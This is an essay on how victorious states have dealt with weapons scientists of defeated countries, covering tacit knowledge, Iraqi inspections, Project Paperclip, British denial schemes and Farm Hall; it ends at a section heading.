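# Neutralizing weapons expertise held by scientists in defeated states

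## What weapons expertise is and why it outlasts the weapons

Weapons expertise is the knowledge and skill needed to design, build and manage a weapons programme. Scientists, engineers, technicians and managers hold it, partly as individuals and partly as teams. When a state loses a war, the victors can destroy its weapons factories and count its stockpiles, but they cannot do the same with a chemist's knowledge and experience. After the surrender, the chemist still has that expertise and may go on to work for a revived programme at home, a foreign government or a civilian employer such as a paint company.

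The problem persists. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Israel killed at least 14 of the country's nuclear scientists. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, judges that the attacks did a lot of damage to the sites but little to Iran's nuclear knowledge. Whether that is right depends on how much of the knowledge is written down and how hard it is to replace the people who know the rest.

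### Tacit knowledge

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi took up this question for nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They begin by distinguishing explicit from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store it, copy it and send it to a stranger. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has fully written down (and perhaps nobody could), so people learn it through practice and by spending time with those who have it. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but almost nobody could teach by letter. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi. The historian Michael Aaron Dennis quotes Polanyi's short version, "we can know more than we can tell", in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*.

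MacKenzie and Spinardi argued, against common belief, that the bomb could be "uninvented". Explicit knowledge, once it has spread widely, will survive anything short of social catastrophe, but tacit knowledge is more fragile. Skills fade when people stop using them, and they die with their holders if no younger colleagues learn them on the job. After a long enough gap (MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest two generations), a state that wanted nuclear weapons back could not simply copy them from the files and would have to do much of the inventing again.

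Part of their evidence is the history of Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems of design. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. The nuclear physics was fairly well understood from the start, and most of the extra people worked on practical problems in metallurgy, explosives and electrical engineering that the physicists had underestimated.

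MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer models needed a designer's judgment about which results to trust. One had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design and had given up. Recruits with good physics degrees needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Many of the interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress that their judgment would decline without testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede this, but reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either.

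Copying a nuclear weapon has taken years even with its design in hand. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists, with Stalin's full backing, took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. American officials have said that China later gave Pakistan the design of a bomb it had already tested, and that Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master a central part of it.

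### Whether documents and new graduates can replace the veterans

Many specialists think this view overstates the importance of veteran scientists. After the killings in Iran, Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who worked on non-proliferation, told the Associated Press that the blueprints will still be around and that "the next generation of Ph.D. students will be able to figure it out" (*Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack*, carried by Arab News, 2025). Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russia's nuclear arsenal, says in the same report that the nuclear material is what matters and that the rest is reasonably well known.

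An experiment from the 1960s partly supports MacKenzie and Spinardi, who place most of the difficulty in building a weapon. The Livermore laboratory in California, the second American weapons laboratory, hired three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the aim was to find out whether a small country could do the same. The physicists produced a design but never had to build it. The experiment is consistent with the history of Los Alamos, because able graduates with a library can produce a design but lack the skills of the workshop and the test site.

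Testing the two views properly would require a programme that has the documents, money and material but no experienced people. Such a programme should get going quickly if Fitzpatrick is right, but be slow and fail early on if MacKenzie and Spinardi are right. The test would also require a programme that has kept its veterans but lost its files. Past programmes match these two cases only roughly.

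- The Soviet Union had the documents without the people, but it also had to build an entire industry to make plutonium. Nobody can say how much of the four years the design work took.
- Britain had the people without most of the documents. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and had to leave their written records behind. Britain nonetheless took five years over its bomb, longer than the Soviet Union, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that veterans are the scarce ingredient. Part of the explanation is that other branches of the British state were slow to release skilled staff. Another part is that the veterans had not seen everything: their knowledge of how to work plutonium, for example, was patchy.
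- Livermore itself, founded in 1952, had full access to the written knowledge of Los Alamos and to the national stock of nuclear material, but few people who had ever designed a bomb. Its first two tests failed, and it had no success until 1955. This is probably the best comparison of the three, because material was not the obstacle. Its designers had, however, chosen to try something new instead of copying, which could explain the failures by itself. And the first tests of the foreign programmes all seem to have worked.

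The standard example of a state losing skills it once had is Fogbank, a classified material in an American submarine warhead. The United States made it in the 1980s, stopped, and needed it again about twenty years later. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the responsible agency lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make it. The problem cost $69 million and delayed the refurbished warhead by at least a year. Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed* quotes the auditors' explanation that the agency had kept few records and almost all the experts had retired or left. Because both records and experts were lacking, the case cannot show which mattered more.

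The Fogbank case may not be mainly about lost knowledge. The auditors also found that the agency opened its new plant about a year late and failed to use a pilot plant as planned. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, sees the whole affair as bad management. The agency said, in answers the Center published, that retirements had complicated the restart, that it had since solved the problems, and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. So a rich state with the rest of its weapons complex intact had recovered a lost skill at a price it could easily afford.

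Dennis calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, which seems about right on this evidence. A programme without experienced people fails more often at the beginning, costs more and takes longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to claim more than that. Later builders know that the task is possible, they can pick up relevant skills in civilian nuclear power or conventional arms, and a government willing to accept a crude weapon might avoid much of the work. South Africa did so to some extent, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper summary of the argument. Dennis adds that the need for tacit knowledge shrinks as manufacturers build it into equipment. Each laboratory once needed a technician with "golden hands" for a standard method of copying DNA, and laboratories now buy a machine for it.

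A victor that acts against experts can delay rearmament by years, but probably not much longer. Waiting for the expertise to fade is also a poor plan, because tacit knowledge takes a career or longer to decay. For the first decade or two after a defeat, most of the people who built the weapons are still alive and able to build them again.

### How few people, and why the team matters

The number of people who matter can be small. The best figures for a defeated state come from UNMOVIC, the UN commission that inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes in 2002 and 2003. UNMOVIC's *Interlinks between Iraq's Weapons Programmes* puts the staff of the chemical programme between 1981 and 1991 at 1,500 to 2,000 people. About 60 of them (3 to 4 per cent) held doctorates, some 200 were engineers, and about 600 were technicians who ran the equipment. The biological programme had about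 100 people, of whom perhaps 25 were key (UNMOVIC calls this a very rough approximation). The commission gives no total for missiles, partly because Iraq could legally work on some kinds of missile and the same people worked on both permitted and banned missiles.

Iraq named about 200 members of its chemical weapons programme. Inspectors identified another 1,400 from documents, including the telephone directory of the main chemical weapons plant and the records of Ba'ath party meetings. About 80 per cent of those with doctorates and 40 per cent of the engineers had studied or trained abroad. A government that has staffed its laboratories this way can do so again by sending more students abroad.

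Much of what the 25 people could do depended on whom they worked with, so a victor may need to deal with more than those 25. Iraq ran its weapons programmes under one central management, which could move experts to whatever work the state wanted most and use early results in new projects. The chemical weapons establishment housed the first biological research group and lent it staff and equipment. UNMOVIC also compares two biological teams. The team under the microbiologist Rihab Taha produced results, while one at the Al Hazen Institute did not. UNMOVIC suggests that practical experience was "perhaps" the reason, as Taha could draw on people who had learned to run industrial fermenters in civilian plants. UNMOVIC's comment about experience is brief and guarded, but it is useful because nearly all the other evidence on tacit knowledge concerns nuclear weapons.

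Managers are easy to overlook because they often know less science than the people they supervise. According to UNMOVIC, a few generals played crucial roles in Iraq's missile work as managers and supervisors. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who had built the Pentagon, ran the American bomb project. The Soviet project's scientists turned out to be amateurs at production, so in 1948 the leadership put an experienced mechanical engineer in charge of it. Iraq's nuclear program, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected, bought a great deal of good foreign equipment but was still short of skilled staff when war came in 1991.

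Judgment is also collective. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe how younger designers in the American laboratories took their results to senior ones for confirmation, and how no design went into production without intensive review by colleagues. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a weapons complex as a large system of materials, skills and institutions, so eroding tacit knowledge is only one part of dismantling it. If this is right, scattering a team might neutralize its expertise nearly as well as removing its members, while removing a few people from a team that stays together might have little effect.

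### What a victor can do with experts

A victor has broadly six options for dealing with weapons experts. It can hire them, as the United States did through Project Paperclip, which brought German and Austrian specialists to America from 1945. It can remove them by force, through deportation or detention. It can ban weapons work and leave them where they are. It can question them, as UN inspectors did in Iraq throughout the 1990s. It can pay them to do civilian work, which officials call redirection. The main example is the former Soviet Union, although it had collapsed rather than lost a war. The aim there, as Agahi puts it, was to reduce the temptation to sell the knowledge, not to make anyone forget it. Finally, it can kill them. Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, two political scientists at Georgia Tech, counted nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which a state captured, threatened,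 injured or killed scientists to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction.

Four questions make it possible to compare methods as different as these.

1. Does the knowledge leave the defeated state?
2. Does it reach someone else?
3. Does it decay?
4. What does the method cost, in money, in lives, in law and in the information that the experts could have given?

A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. Hiring scientists takes their knowledge out of the defeated country, but gives it to the employer and keeps it in daily use. A ban should let skills fade, but engineers with no work at home have good reason to look for it abroad. Killing a scientist prevents a rival from recruiting them, but it also means they can't tell inspectors what the programme had done, and their students can carry on the work.

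### Germany and Iraq

Germany surrendered unconditionally in May 1945. In June the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France took supreme authority over the country, and each governed its own zone. Germany had no government to object until 1949, when two German states were founded, and the occupying powers kept important rights over both until 1955. Each power could search, arrest and recruit more or less as it liked, but only in its own zone. The four were also rivals, and Allied and Soviet forces had begun racing to capture German scientists before the war ended, as the Georgia Tech researchers note, both to stop a German bomb and to use the scientists in their own programmes.

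Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove its army out in February 1991. Saddam Hussein's government stayed in power. That April the UN Security Council required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, under inspection. A commission called UNSCOM carried out inspections from 1991 to 1998, and UNMOVIC took over in 2002. The IAEA handled nuclear matters throughout. The inspectors could enter sites and destroy equipment, but the scientists they wanted to talk to still lived under Saddam's government, and most still worked for it. In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded and removed that government. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led body that searched the country for banned weapons, could then question many of the same scientists during the occupation.

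## Recruiting the enemy's scientists: the American and British programmes after 1945

From 1945 the United States and Britain hired German specialists for two reasons. The first, which American officials called exploitation, was to use a defeated enemy's experts in their own programmes. The word sounds harsher now than it did then. Hall (2016), in *British Exploitation of German Science and Technology from War to Post-War, 1943-1948*, notes that officials treated it as a synonym for utilisation. The second reason was denial, which meant keeping the same experts away from a rival, whether or not the hirer had any use for them. A government pursuing denial has to find a place for everyone the rival might want, not only for the people whose knowledge it lacks. Both programmes began mainly as exploitation and moved towards denial.

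### Finding the specialists

Allied intelligence units began searching for German scientists before the war ended. Between 1944 and 1947 they wrote more than 3,000 reports on research in German universities and companies and named the key people in each, according to *Physicists as reparations?* (Hagmann, 2023). In 1943 the German government had started recalling scientists from the front to do weapons research, and the engineer Werner Osenberg listed those who had passed a political check. In March 1945 a Polish laboratory technician at Bonn University found pieces of Osenberg's list stuffed in a toilet. The list reached British intelligence and then the Americans. Major Robert Staver of the US Army's ordnance branch used it to draw up his own list of rocket engineers, with Wernher von Braun, the technical head of the V-2 missile programme, at the top.

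The next step was to hold and question people. The Allies set up an Enemy Personnel Exploitation Section in May 1945, and within a year it had an index of 18,000 cards and 400 dossiers. Senior specialists went to Kransberg Castle, north of Frankfurt, where British and American officers interrogated them and had them write reports on their wartime work. The occupation forces "froze" many others, requiring them to stay near their homes in case they were needed for more questioning. By September 1945 about 5,000 specialists were frozen, most of them without a job, and the British unit responsible warned that it could not keep this up for much longer.

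Staver at first planned only to interview the rocket engineers, but what he heard changed his mind. On 22 May 1945 he forwarded a telegram to Washington urging the army to bring 100 of the 400 detained specialists to America, because they could help in the war against Japan.

### From contract to citizenship

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff approved the programme in July 1945 under the name Overcast. Its stated purpose was to shorten the war with Japan and to help American military research afterwards. A new body under the Joint Chiefs, the Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency (JIOA), took charge of it. In August the army offered the rocket engineers one-year contracts, and 127 of them accepted. The first seven, including von Braun, arrived in September, after Japan had surrendered. British officials had doubted that the research could produce anything in time for that war, but had not said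 so.

In November 1945 the programme became Project Paperclip, named after the paperclips on the candidates' files. It had been secret for only a few months when the *New York Times* reported the arrival of groups of specialists that November.

The recruits had no visas and lived in military custody. *Programs of denial* (Schroeder, 2019) describes how the army had planned a short operation and meant to keep them in custody for as long as they worked. The State Department liked this plan because it wanted control over who had access to German technical knowledge. In early 1946 the military decided it wanted to keep the specialists for good, and the State Department, which issued visas, had to find a lawful way to admit them. That September President Truman raised the limit to 1,000 specialists.

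Tension with the Soviet Union was one reason for the change. Another, according to Schroeder, was that the army was short of money and family housing, and a specialist who left custody and settled as an American freed a place for the next recruit. These shortages held back recruitment more than the State Department did, although officers blamed the diplomats.

Hans Ziegler, an electrical engineer, went through every stage of the process. His department had supplied the German forces with fuses for bombs, shells and mines. Most recruits were invited, but Ziegler sought a job with the Americans himself. The US Army Signal Corps, which handled military communications, gave him a contract in March 1947 and brought him to its laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey. An officer there reported regularly on his work and behaviour, and investigators read his private letters. In May 1949, the Signal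 Corps sent him on a business trip to Niagara Falls with an officer as escort. The two crossed into Canada and came back, which gave Ziegler a legal entry into the United States. In early 1950, some other specialists entered legally through the American consulate in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, across the border from Texas.

Ziegler became a permanent resident in 1952 and a citizen in 1954. In November 1952 he travelled with an army delegation to Vienna, Heidelberg, Salzburg and Berlin to hire 60 young experts, who could earn far more in America than in West Germany.

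That trip belonged to a later phase, when the programme had less and less to do with a defeated enemy's weapons. Many American physicists had left government laboratories for universities and industry after the war, and the military needed replacements. Paperclip became Project 63 and then, in 1956, the Defense Scientist Immigration Program. One of its first recruits was Gernot Winkler, an Austrian working in a distillery who knew the theory of how microwaves travel through the atmosphere. He later ran the US Naval Observatory's time service for 30 years. The JIOA closed in 1962, and historians still do not know exactly when the immigration programme stopped.

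### From exploitation to denial

The idea of denial was there from the beginning, although Hagmann dates its growth to the worsening of relations with the Soviet Union. General Groves of the American bomb project later described the capture of the physicist Werner Heisenberg as "worth more to us than ten divisions of Germans". In a passage that Hall quotes, he added that Heisenberg would have been invaluable to the Russians. The American project was far ahead of the German one and did not need Heisenberg, so nearly all the value of capturing him lay in keeping him from the Russians.

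By the second half of 1946, denying German experts to a potential enemy was close to official policy. An undated British government paper, which History Commons reproduces, reports unofficial news that the Americans had just decided to remove about 1,000 German experts and their families "expressly to deny them to a potentially hostile power". The figure matches the limit Truman approved in September 1946, so the paper probably refers to that decision. That October, the Soviet Union deported more than 2,500 specialists from its zone of Germany, which did a lot to settle the argument in London and Washington.

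A top-secret American memorandum of 13 April 1949 shows how far denial could extend. It sorted Austrian scientists into four lists, including List C, for Austrian citizens whose return to Austria "should be forestalled at all costs" because Vienna lay in the middle of the Soviet zone. List C included Lise Meitner, Erwin Schrödinger and Wolfgang Pauli.

None of the three had worked on Hitler's weapons, and all lived outside Austria and Germany: Meitner in Sweden, Schrödinger in Ireland and Pauli in Switzerland. Nobody was proposing to question them about a German programme or bring them to a laboratory in New Jersey, so their place on an American list of critical scientists makes sense only as denial. A great physicist who came home to Vienna might end up working for Moscow, by choice or otherwise. Denial had limits here, because the United States had no custody over these people and could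 do little more than hope that they stayed away. Schrödinger did go back to Vienna in 1956, a year after the occupation ended.

The same thinking may explain why the United States recruited some of the scientists who did come. Editha Karl-Kroupa, a chemist internationally known for her work on radium, arrived with her husband in June 1953. The JIOA put them up in a New York hotel that it used for specialists who had no government contract yet and were still in custody. Most government laboratories either had no interest in her or expected delays over her security clearance. The agency then wrote to more than 20 large companies, including Shell, General Motors and Ford, before Monsanto hired her as an analytical chemist in January 1954. This search suggests that the agency had not brought her over for a particular job.

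### How many people came

Estimates of the programme's size differ by a factor of more than two, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 642 | May 1945 to December 1952 | Specialists who entered the United States under Paperclip and related programmes, including some who were neither German nor Austrian |
| About 900 | Not specified | Germans and Austrians only, as estimated by the historian Michael Neufeld |
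| 1,704 | 1945 to 1958 | Names in the JIOA's case files |
| About 1,600 | 1945 to 1959 | The popular total for specialists taken to America |

The first two figures fit together well enough, since recruitment went on for years after 1952 and 94 people came in 1959 alone. The case files are the difficulty. The National Archives' *Records of the Secretary of Defense (RG 330)* describes them as dossiers on over 1,500 people "who were brought to the United States". Hagmann, who has worked with individual files, says that they include people who came by other routes and people who never left Europe. He is probably right, as an agency that draws up target lists will open files on people it does not get. (The archive also has no file for von Braun, because the JIOA's set reached it without one.)

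The popular figure of 1,600 is close to the number of files and well above any count of entrants, so it may well have started as a count of files. If so, the programme moved a little over half as many Germans and Austrians as people usually say. None of these figures includes wives and children.

### The recruits' Nazi records

American investigators checked each candidate's criminal record and political past, asked about membership of Nazi organisations, and interviewed people who knew the candidate. Membership of the Nazi party did not rule anybody out. The Americans also did not always wait for rulings from the German denazification courts, which examined people's pasts as part of the Allied policy of removing Nazis from public life. Ziegler left for New Jersey before one of these courts had ruled on his case, and the court later dropped it because he was not there.

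The main obstacle was American immigration law, which restricted the entry of fascists. State Department officials did not want to be blamed for breaking it, so they insisted on lawful procedures for every application. They later gave way, letting the Joint Chiefs of Staff authorize visas in late 1946 and, in late 1947, leaving the military and the Justice Department to decide whether a specialist was a security risk. Schroeder reads this as a compromise that let the State Department help the programme while avoiding responsibility for it. It also gave the military, which most wanted the specialists, a large say in whether they were safe to admit.

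In the 1950s the screeners mostly switched from looking for Nazis to looking for communists, and in 1955 they began using polygraphs as part of the screening. Nobody knows how many candidates they rejected because of the tests. The worst known security failure involved William Whalen, a former director of the JIOA, rather than any of the recruits. He went to prison in 1967 for passing military secrets to the Soviet Union.

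Three of the files that the National Archives highlights concern men whom the screening let through. Georg Rickhey had been an official at the underground V-2 factory at Nordhausen, where concentration camp prisoners did much of the work. He came to America in 1946 and left in 1947 to face an American military tribunal, which acquitted him. Walter Schreiber had been instrumental in medical experiments on concentration camp prisoners. He fled to Argentina in 1952 after a newspaper column exposed him. Arthur Rudolph, a V-2 engineer, stayed until 1984, when the Justice Department discovered his part in the persecution of prisoners at Nordhausen. By then he had received NASA's highest medal. Von Braun, who had been a Nazi Party member and an SS officer, almost received the Presidential Medal of Freedom in the 1970s, but an adviser to President Ford objected.

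The plainest objection at the time was that the programme rewarded men who should have faced a court. The State Department worried that the United States was being hypocritical by telling Latin American governments not to hire Germans while hiring them itself. In Germany the complaint was about reparations. Werner Kliefoth, a nuclear physicist and the mayor of Heidenheim, argued in 1947 that the country could rebuild its dismantled factories but could not replace its lost scientists. Hagmann answers that many of them went willingly, for better pay and laboratories, and that historians should also count those who came back.

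The defenders had two replies. William Jowitt, Britain's Lord Chancellor, gave the first in March 1946, when a member of the House of Lords challenged him about the British programme. He said "I am willing to risk their being Nazis", in a speech quoted in *A Completely Open Race* (Hall, 2019). He thought they probably were Nazis, but he cared about whether they were skilled and could teach the British something new. Truman gave the second reply in 1963, when he recalled that tension with Moscow had left him no choice but to approve Paperclip. The modern debate is still similar. *Operation Paperclip* (Watkins, 2014), a review of Annie Jacobsen's book for the CIA's journal, reports that Jacobsen questions the morality of hiring SS men but weighs this against how dangerous Stalin's Soviet Union looked in those years. The review sums up the conflict between prosecutors and intelligence officers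 as "hang them" against "hire them!".

Jowitt's reply defended exploitation, and it applies only to people with rare skills. Truman's reply covers anyone the Soviet Union might have hired, but it justifies less than the programme gave them. To keep engineers from working for the Soviet Union, a government has to give them some reason to stay in the West, but that reason does not obviously have to be American citizenship or the management of a laboratory. The best counterargument is that people will not accept a poorer arrangement for long, and most of the evidence for that comes from Britain.

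### Britain and Operation Surgeon

The British chiefs of staff worried in August 1945 that hiring Germans would keep part of Germany's war potential alive, look hypocritical and annoy the public. They went ahead because they expected the Russians to hire any German technician they could find. Clement Attlee's government approved the scheme on 31 August.

Operation Surgeon was the aircraft part of the British effort. It had begun that July at research stations in the British zone, above all the aeronautical institute at Völkenrode near Braunschweig. Officials had 180 German experts write monographs on their wartime research, and by November 1946 expected 252 from Völkenrode alone. The Allies had banned warlike research in Germany, so the British classed the writing as interrogation.

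Surgeon also had a denial list of 1,500 scientists and technicians whom Britain meant to remove from Germany "whether they like it or not", for fear that they would otherwise help the Soviet Union build a superior force of long-range bombers. Only about 100 of those who left in 1946 and 1947 chose to work for Britain. Many on the list had already offered their services in the Commonwealth, Sweden, Switzerland or South America, and regarded the Soviet Union as a last resort. Their preferences probably did as much as the list to keep them from working for the Soviet Union.

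It is unclear how much force Britain used. Its defence ministries insisted on volunteers because they wanted people who would cooperate. But DW's *Secret Documents* (2007), which follows a *Guardian* report, cites declassified files that describe a British unit abducting German scientists over several years and putting them to work in ministries and firms. In August 1946 a British official in Germany complained that soldiers were seizing specialists in the middle of the night without giving reasons. The unit's commander replied that it had moved over 1,000 Germans and that only one other person had complained.

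British recruitment was slow. By October 1946, when the Americans were aiming for 1,000 specialists, the main defence scheme had 33 under contract, and it reached 172 by the time it closed in 1949. Britain took many more for civilian industry, and Hall puts the total at more than 800. The terms were poor. A recruit started on a six-month contract at no more than £800 a year, could not own a car or a camera, could not travel more than five miles and had to be indoors by midnight. In April 1948 the aerodynamicist Dietrich Küchemann, who later helped to design Concorde, asked the Ministry of Supply, on behalf of his German colleagues, for normal terms and some certainty about the future, but his letter went unanswered.

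Denial became formal British policy in December 1946, when the cabinet's Defence Committee agreed to keep from the Russians any German scientist within British reach who could add substantially to Soviet war potential. The main instrument was Operation Matchbox, a set of "transit hotels" in the British zone where specialists and their families could live while they waited for a job. The hotels filled up quickly. By April 1948 they had housed 321 specialists, 286 of whom the British government had taken on as paid consultants. Some were plainly valuable, such as a team of 15 who had developed turbines for high-speed underwater vessels.

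Matchbox officials were less good at deciding whom they needed. Ernst Schnubel applied with what he called a death ray, which he said would work against atom bombs, gangsters and garden pests. Officials did not take him seriously, but they did let in others of doubtful worth. Bertie Blount, a British official and persistent critic of the policy, complained that the hotels had become permanent homes, at the taxpayer's expense, for people who should have been working elsewhere. Such admissions are to be expected when the aim is to deny scientists to the Soviet Union, because it is safer to accept someone when nobody knows whether the Soviet Union wants him.

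Some specialists got neither a job nor a hotel room. Heinz Peukert wrote monographs for Operation Surgeon at Völkenrode until February 1947, when the Ministry of Supply told him to take no other work without its permission. Seven months later he wrote that he had no income, had trouble getting a ration card and would gladly work in Britain, South Africa or Canada. The ministry had still not settled his case in December. British intelligence officers warned that specialists whom Britain had brought out of the Soviet zone might go back if nobody employed them. Paul Schröder, a leading mathematician of rocketry, had fallen on hard times after working for the British. In March 1950 the offer of a two-year contract stopped him from going to work for the Soviets.

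### How well denial worked

Some of the people the Americans approached refused to come, often because they wanted to rebuild research in Germany. Others came but later went home. The US Air Force had imported 260 specialists by 1952, and 36 of them had returned to Germany. Georg Joos, a former head of research at the optics firm Carl Zeiss, went back after a few years, while several of his Zeiss colleagues stayed. Of the first 16 specialists at Fort Monmouth to take the oath for permanent residence, 11 were still working there 20 years later.

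Whether a scientist's return to Germany counts as a failure depends on which country the policy was meant to deprive of expertise. A physicist who moved back to Munich in 1950 was still out of Soviet hands, but Germany had regained an expert, perhaps better trained than before. The British chiefs of staff had anticipated this in June 1945, when they argued that the Allies should not commit to sending anyone home, because the specialists would leave knowing British or American methods as well as German ones. But both governments worried far more about the Soviet Union than about a German revival, and the returns mattered less as West Germany became an ally.

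Recruitment kept the expertise in use instead of letting it decay. Von Braun's group moved together to the army's rocket centre at Huntsville, Alabama, in 1950, with more than 130 Paperclip recruits, and went on to NASA in 1960. Watkins credits von Braun and another 120 Germans with developing the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right that skills survive through use and through teams, recruitment was a very good way to preserve them.

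The effect on Soviet weapons is much harder to measure. In April 1948 British intelligence in Germany reported that the loss of some good specialists had slowed the design departments of Junkers, Heinkel and BMW, all then under Soviet management. This report came from the people who ran the policy, and it did not estimate the delay. An earlier British intelligence report, from August 1946, judged that the effort "may have delayed Russian developments" but had "hardly prevented them", and that the main value of securing a first-rate man was to save time. Hall quotes this as a verdict on the policy, and it fits his own view that Soviet scientific resources were too large for denial to do more. However, the report was written before the cabinet adopted denial and before Matchbox opened.

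The Soviet Union deported about 2,500 specialists in October 1946, nearly three times Neufeld's estimate of all the Germans and Austrians who went to the United States. The Western Allies tried hardest in nuclear physics, even bombing a uranium plant in the future Soviet zone. Yet the CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent* concedes that "the sweep could not be clean", and the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz was among those who went to the Soviet Union.

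Denial also depends on guessing correctly which knowledge the rival lacks. The planners of Operation Surgeon feared that German aircraft experts could help the Soviet Union build better bombers. But British jet engines were by then much better than German ones, and both the Soviet Union and the United States copied the British designs after the war.

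## Removing and detaining scientists by force: the Soviet deportation, Jena and Farm Hall

Specialists who had a choice could turn down a contract, hold out for a better one or go home after a few years. Governments that did not want to take that risk moved people first and settled the terms later. The US Army did this in Thuringia in the summer of 1945, Britain with ten nuclear scientists, and the Soviet Union with well over 2,000 people in a single night. Force can put scientists beyond a rival's reach, but it is less clear whether it also gives the captor their knowledge, because people pass on tacit knowledge by working alongside others, and captives have reasons to work slowly.

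### The evacuation of Jena

American troops captured Jena, the home of Carl Zeiss, in April 1945. The Allies had already assigned the region to the Soviet zone, so the Americans had to leave at the start of July. Hagmann recounts that the US Army moved 400 scientists and their families from Jena to Heidenheim, in the American zone. It is hard to refuse an army evacuation, though some of them may have been glad to go.

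The Americans offered jobs in the United States to only a few of the 400, so for most of them the move served only to keep their expertise from the Soviets. One of the few was Alexander Smakula, who had invented antireflective coatings for lenses. He had first appeared on a British list, and the Americans got him by trading another crystal specialist to British intelligence.

The evacuation left many people behind, and in October 1946 the Soviet Union was still able to deport designers and production staff from Zeiss and the Jena glassworks. Much the same happened with rockets. The Americans had taken about 100 finished V-2s from the Nordhausen area, and more than 500 leading rocket engineers had surrendered to them. Even so, by October 1946 the Soviet rocket organisation in Germany employed 733 Soviet specialists and at least 5,000 Germans.

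Its German head, Helmut Gröttrup, came from the American zone. He had been a deputy for electrical systems and missile control at Peenemünde, where the V-2 was developed. In August 1945 Boris Chertok, a Soviet rocket engineer, won him over by offering him his own design office. Although Gröttrup was living under American control, he was free to accept a better offer, so the Soviet Union could recruit him.

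### Farm Hall

From 3 July 1945 to 3 January 1946, Britain held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge that belonged to the secret service. Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of the American Alsos mission that searched for German atomic research, had picked them. All but Max von Laue had worked on the German uranium project. The other nine were Werner Heisenberg, Otto Hahn, Walther Gerlach, Kurt Diebner, Paul Harteck, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Karl Wirtz, Erich Bagge and Horst Korsching.

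R. V. Jones, a British intelligence scientist, suggested Farm Hall, partly because he had heard that an American general thought the best way to deal with Germany's nuclear physicists was to shoot them. Jones also advised fitting hidden microphones before the scientists arrived, since senior prisoners often gave away more in private talk than under questioning. A team of eight listened in and wrote down about a tenth of what they heard. Their 24 reports went to London and to General Groves.

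The most useful evidence came on 6 August, when the scientists learned of the bombing of Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the weapon had anything to do with uranium. The nine o'clock news convinced them all, and they tried to work out how the Americans had done it. Their talk suggested that Heisenberg had greatly overestimated how much uranium a bomb needed, and that Germany had not got beyond early theory. Some said they were glad to have failed, while Gerlach was dismayed.

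The scientists at Farm Hall may have chosen their words for hidden listeners. Diebner had wondered aloud on 6 July whether the house had microphones, although Heisenberg thought the British too old-fashioned for that. This possibility is a reason to distrust their remarks about conscience, which they made after they knew that the bomb worked. It is a weaker reason to doubt that their confusion about the physics was real, because that confusion embarrassed them in front of one another.

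The historian Christoph Mick, in *Serving Two Dictators*, says that Britain brought the physicists to Farm Hall to put them out of Soviet reach. The microphones point to a different purpose, which was to find out how close Germany had come to a bomb. Both purposes were probably real, but denial explains more. Goudsmit had concluded by November 1944 that there was no German bomb, though some Americans still doubted it. The Allies could also have bugged a house in Germany, whereas England was out of reach of Soviet recruiters and of French ones too. (Most of Heisenberg's institute had moved to Hechingen, which became part of the French zone.)

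Farm Hall kept the German scientists from working for the Soviet Union only briefly, and it came late. After six months the men returned to the British zone of Germany, and their own wishes again largely determined whether they stayed out of Soviet service. The Soviet Union also already had many of their papers. Pavel Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, describes how a Soviet team reached Heisenberg's old institute in Berlin on 4 May 1945 and found the archive intact, because the deputy director had never received the order to destroy it. The archive included Heisenberg's calculations of how large a reactor had to be, but Soviet physicists later recalled that these were of little use to them because they could already solve much harder cases.

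The Soviet project lacked expertise of a more practical kind. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* includes the production and casting of uranium metal among the things that German scientists had learned to do by 1945. Nikolaus Riehl, the chief scientist of Germany's main uranium producer, the Auer company, knew that work well and was not at Farm Hall. He had moved to a village west of Berlin, hoping that British or American troops would get there first. In mid-May two Soviet physicists in the uniforms of secret police colonels found him and asked him to come to Berlin for a few days, but he did not get home for ten years.

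### The deportation of October 1946

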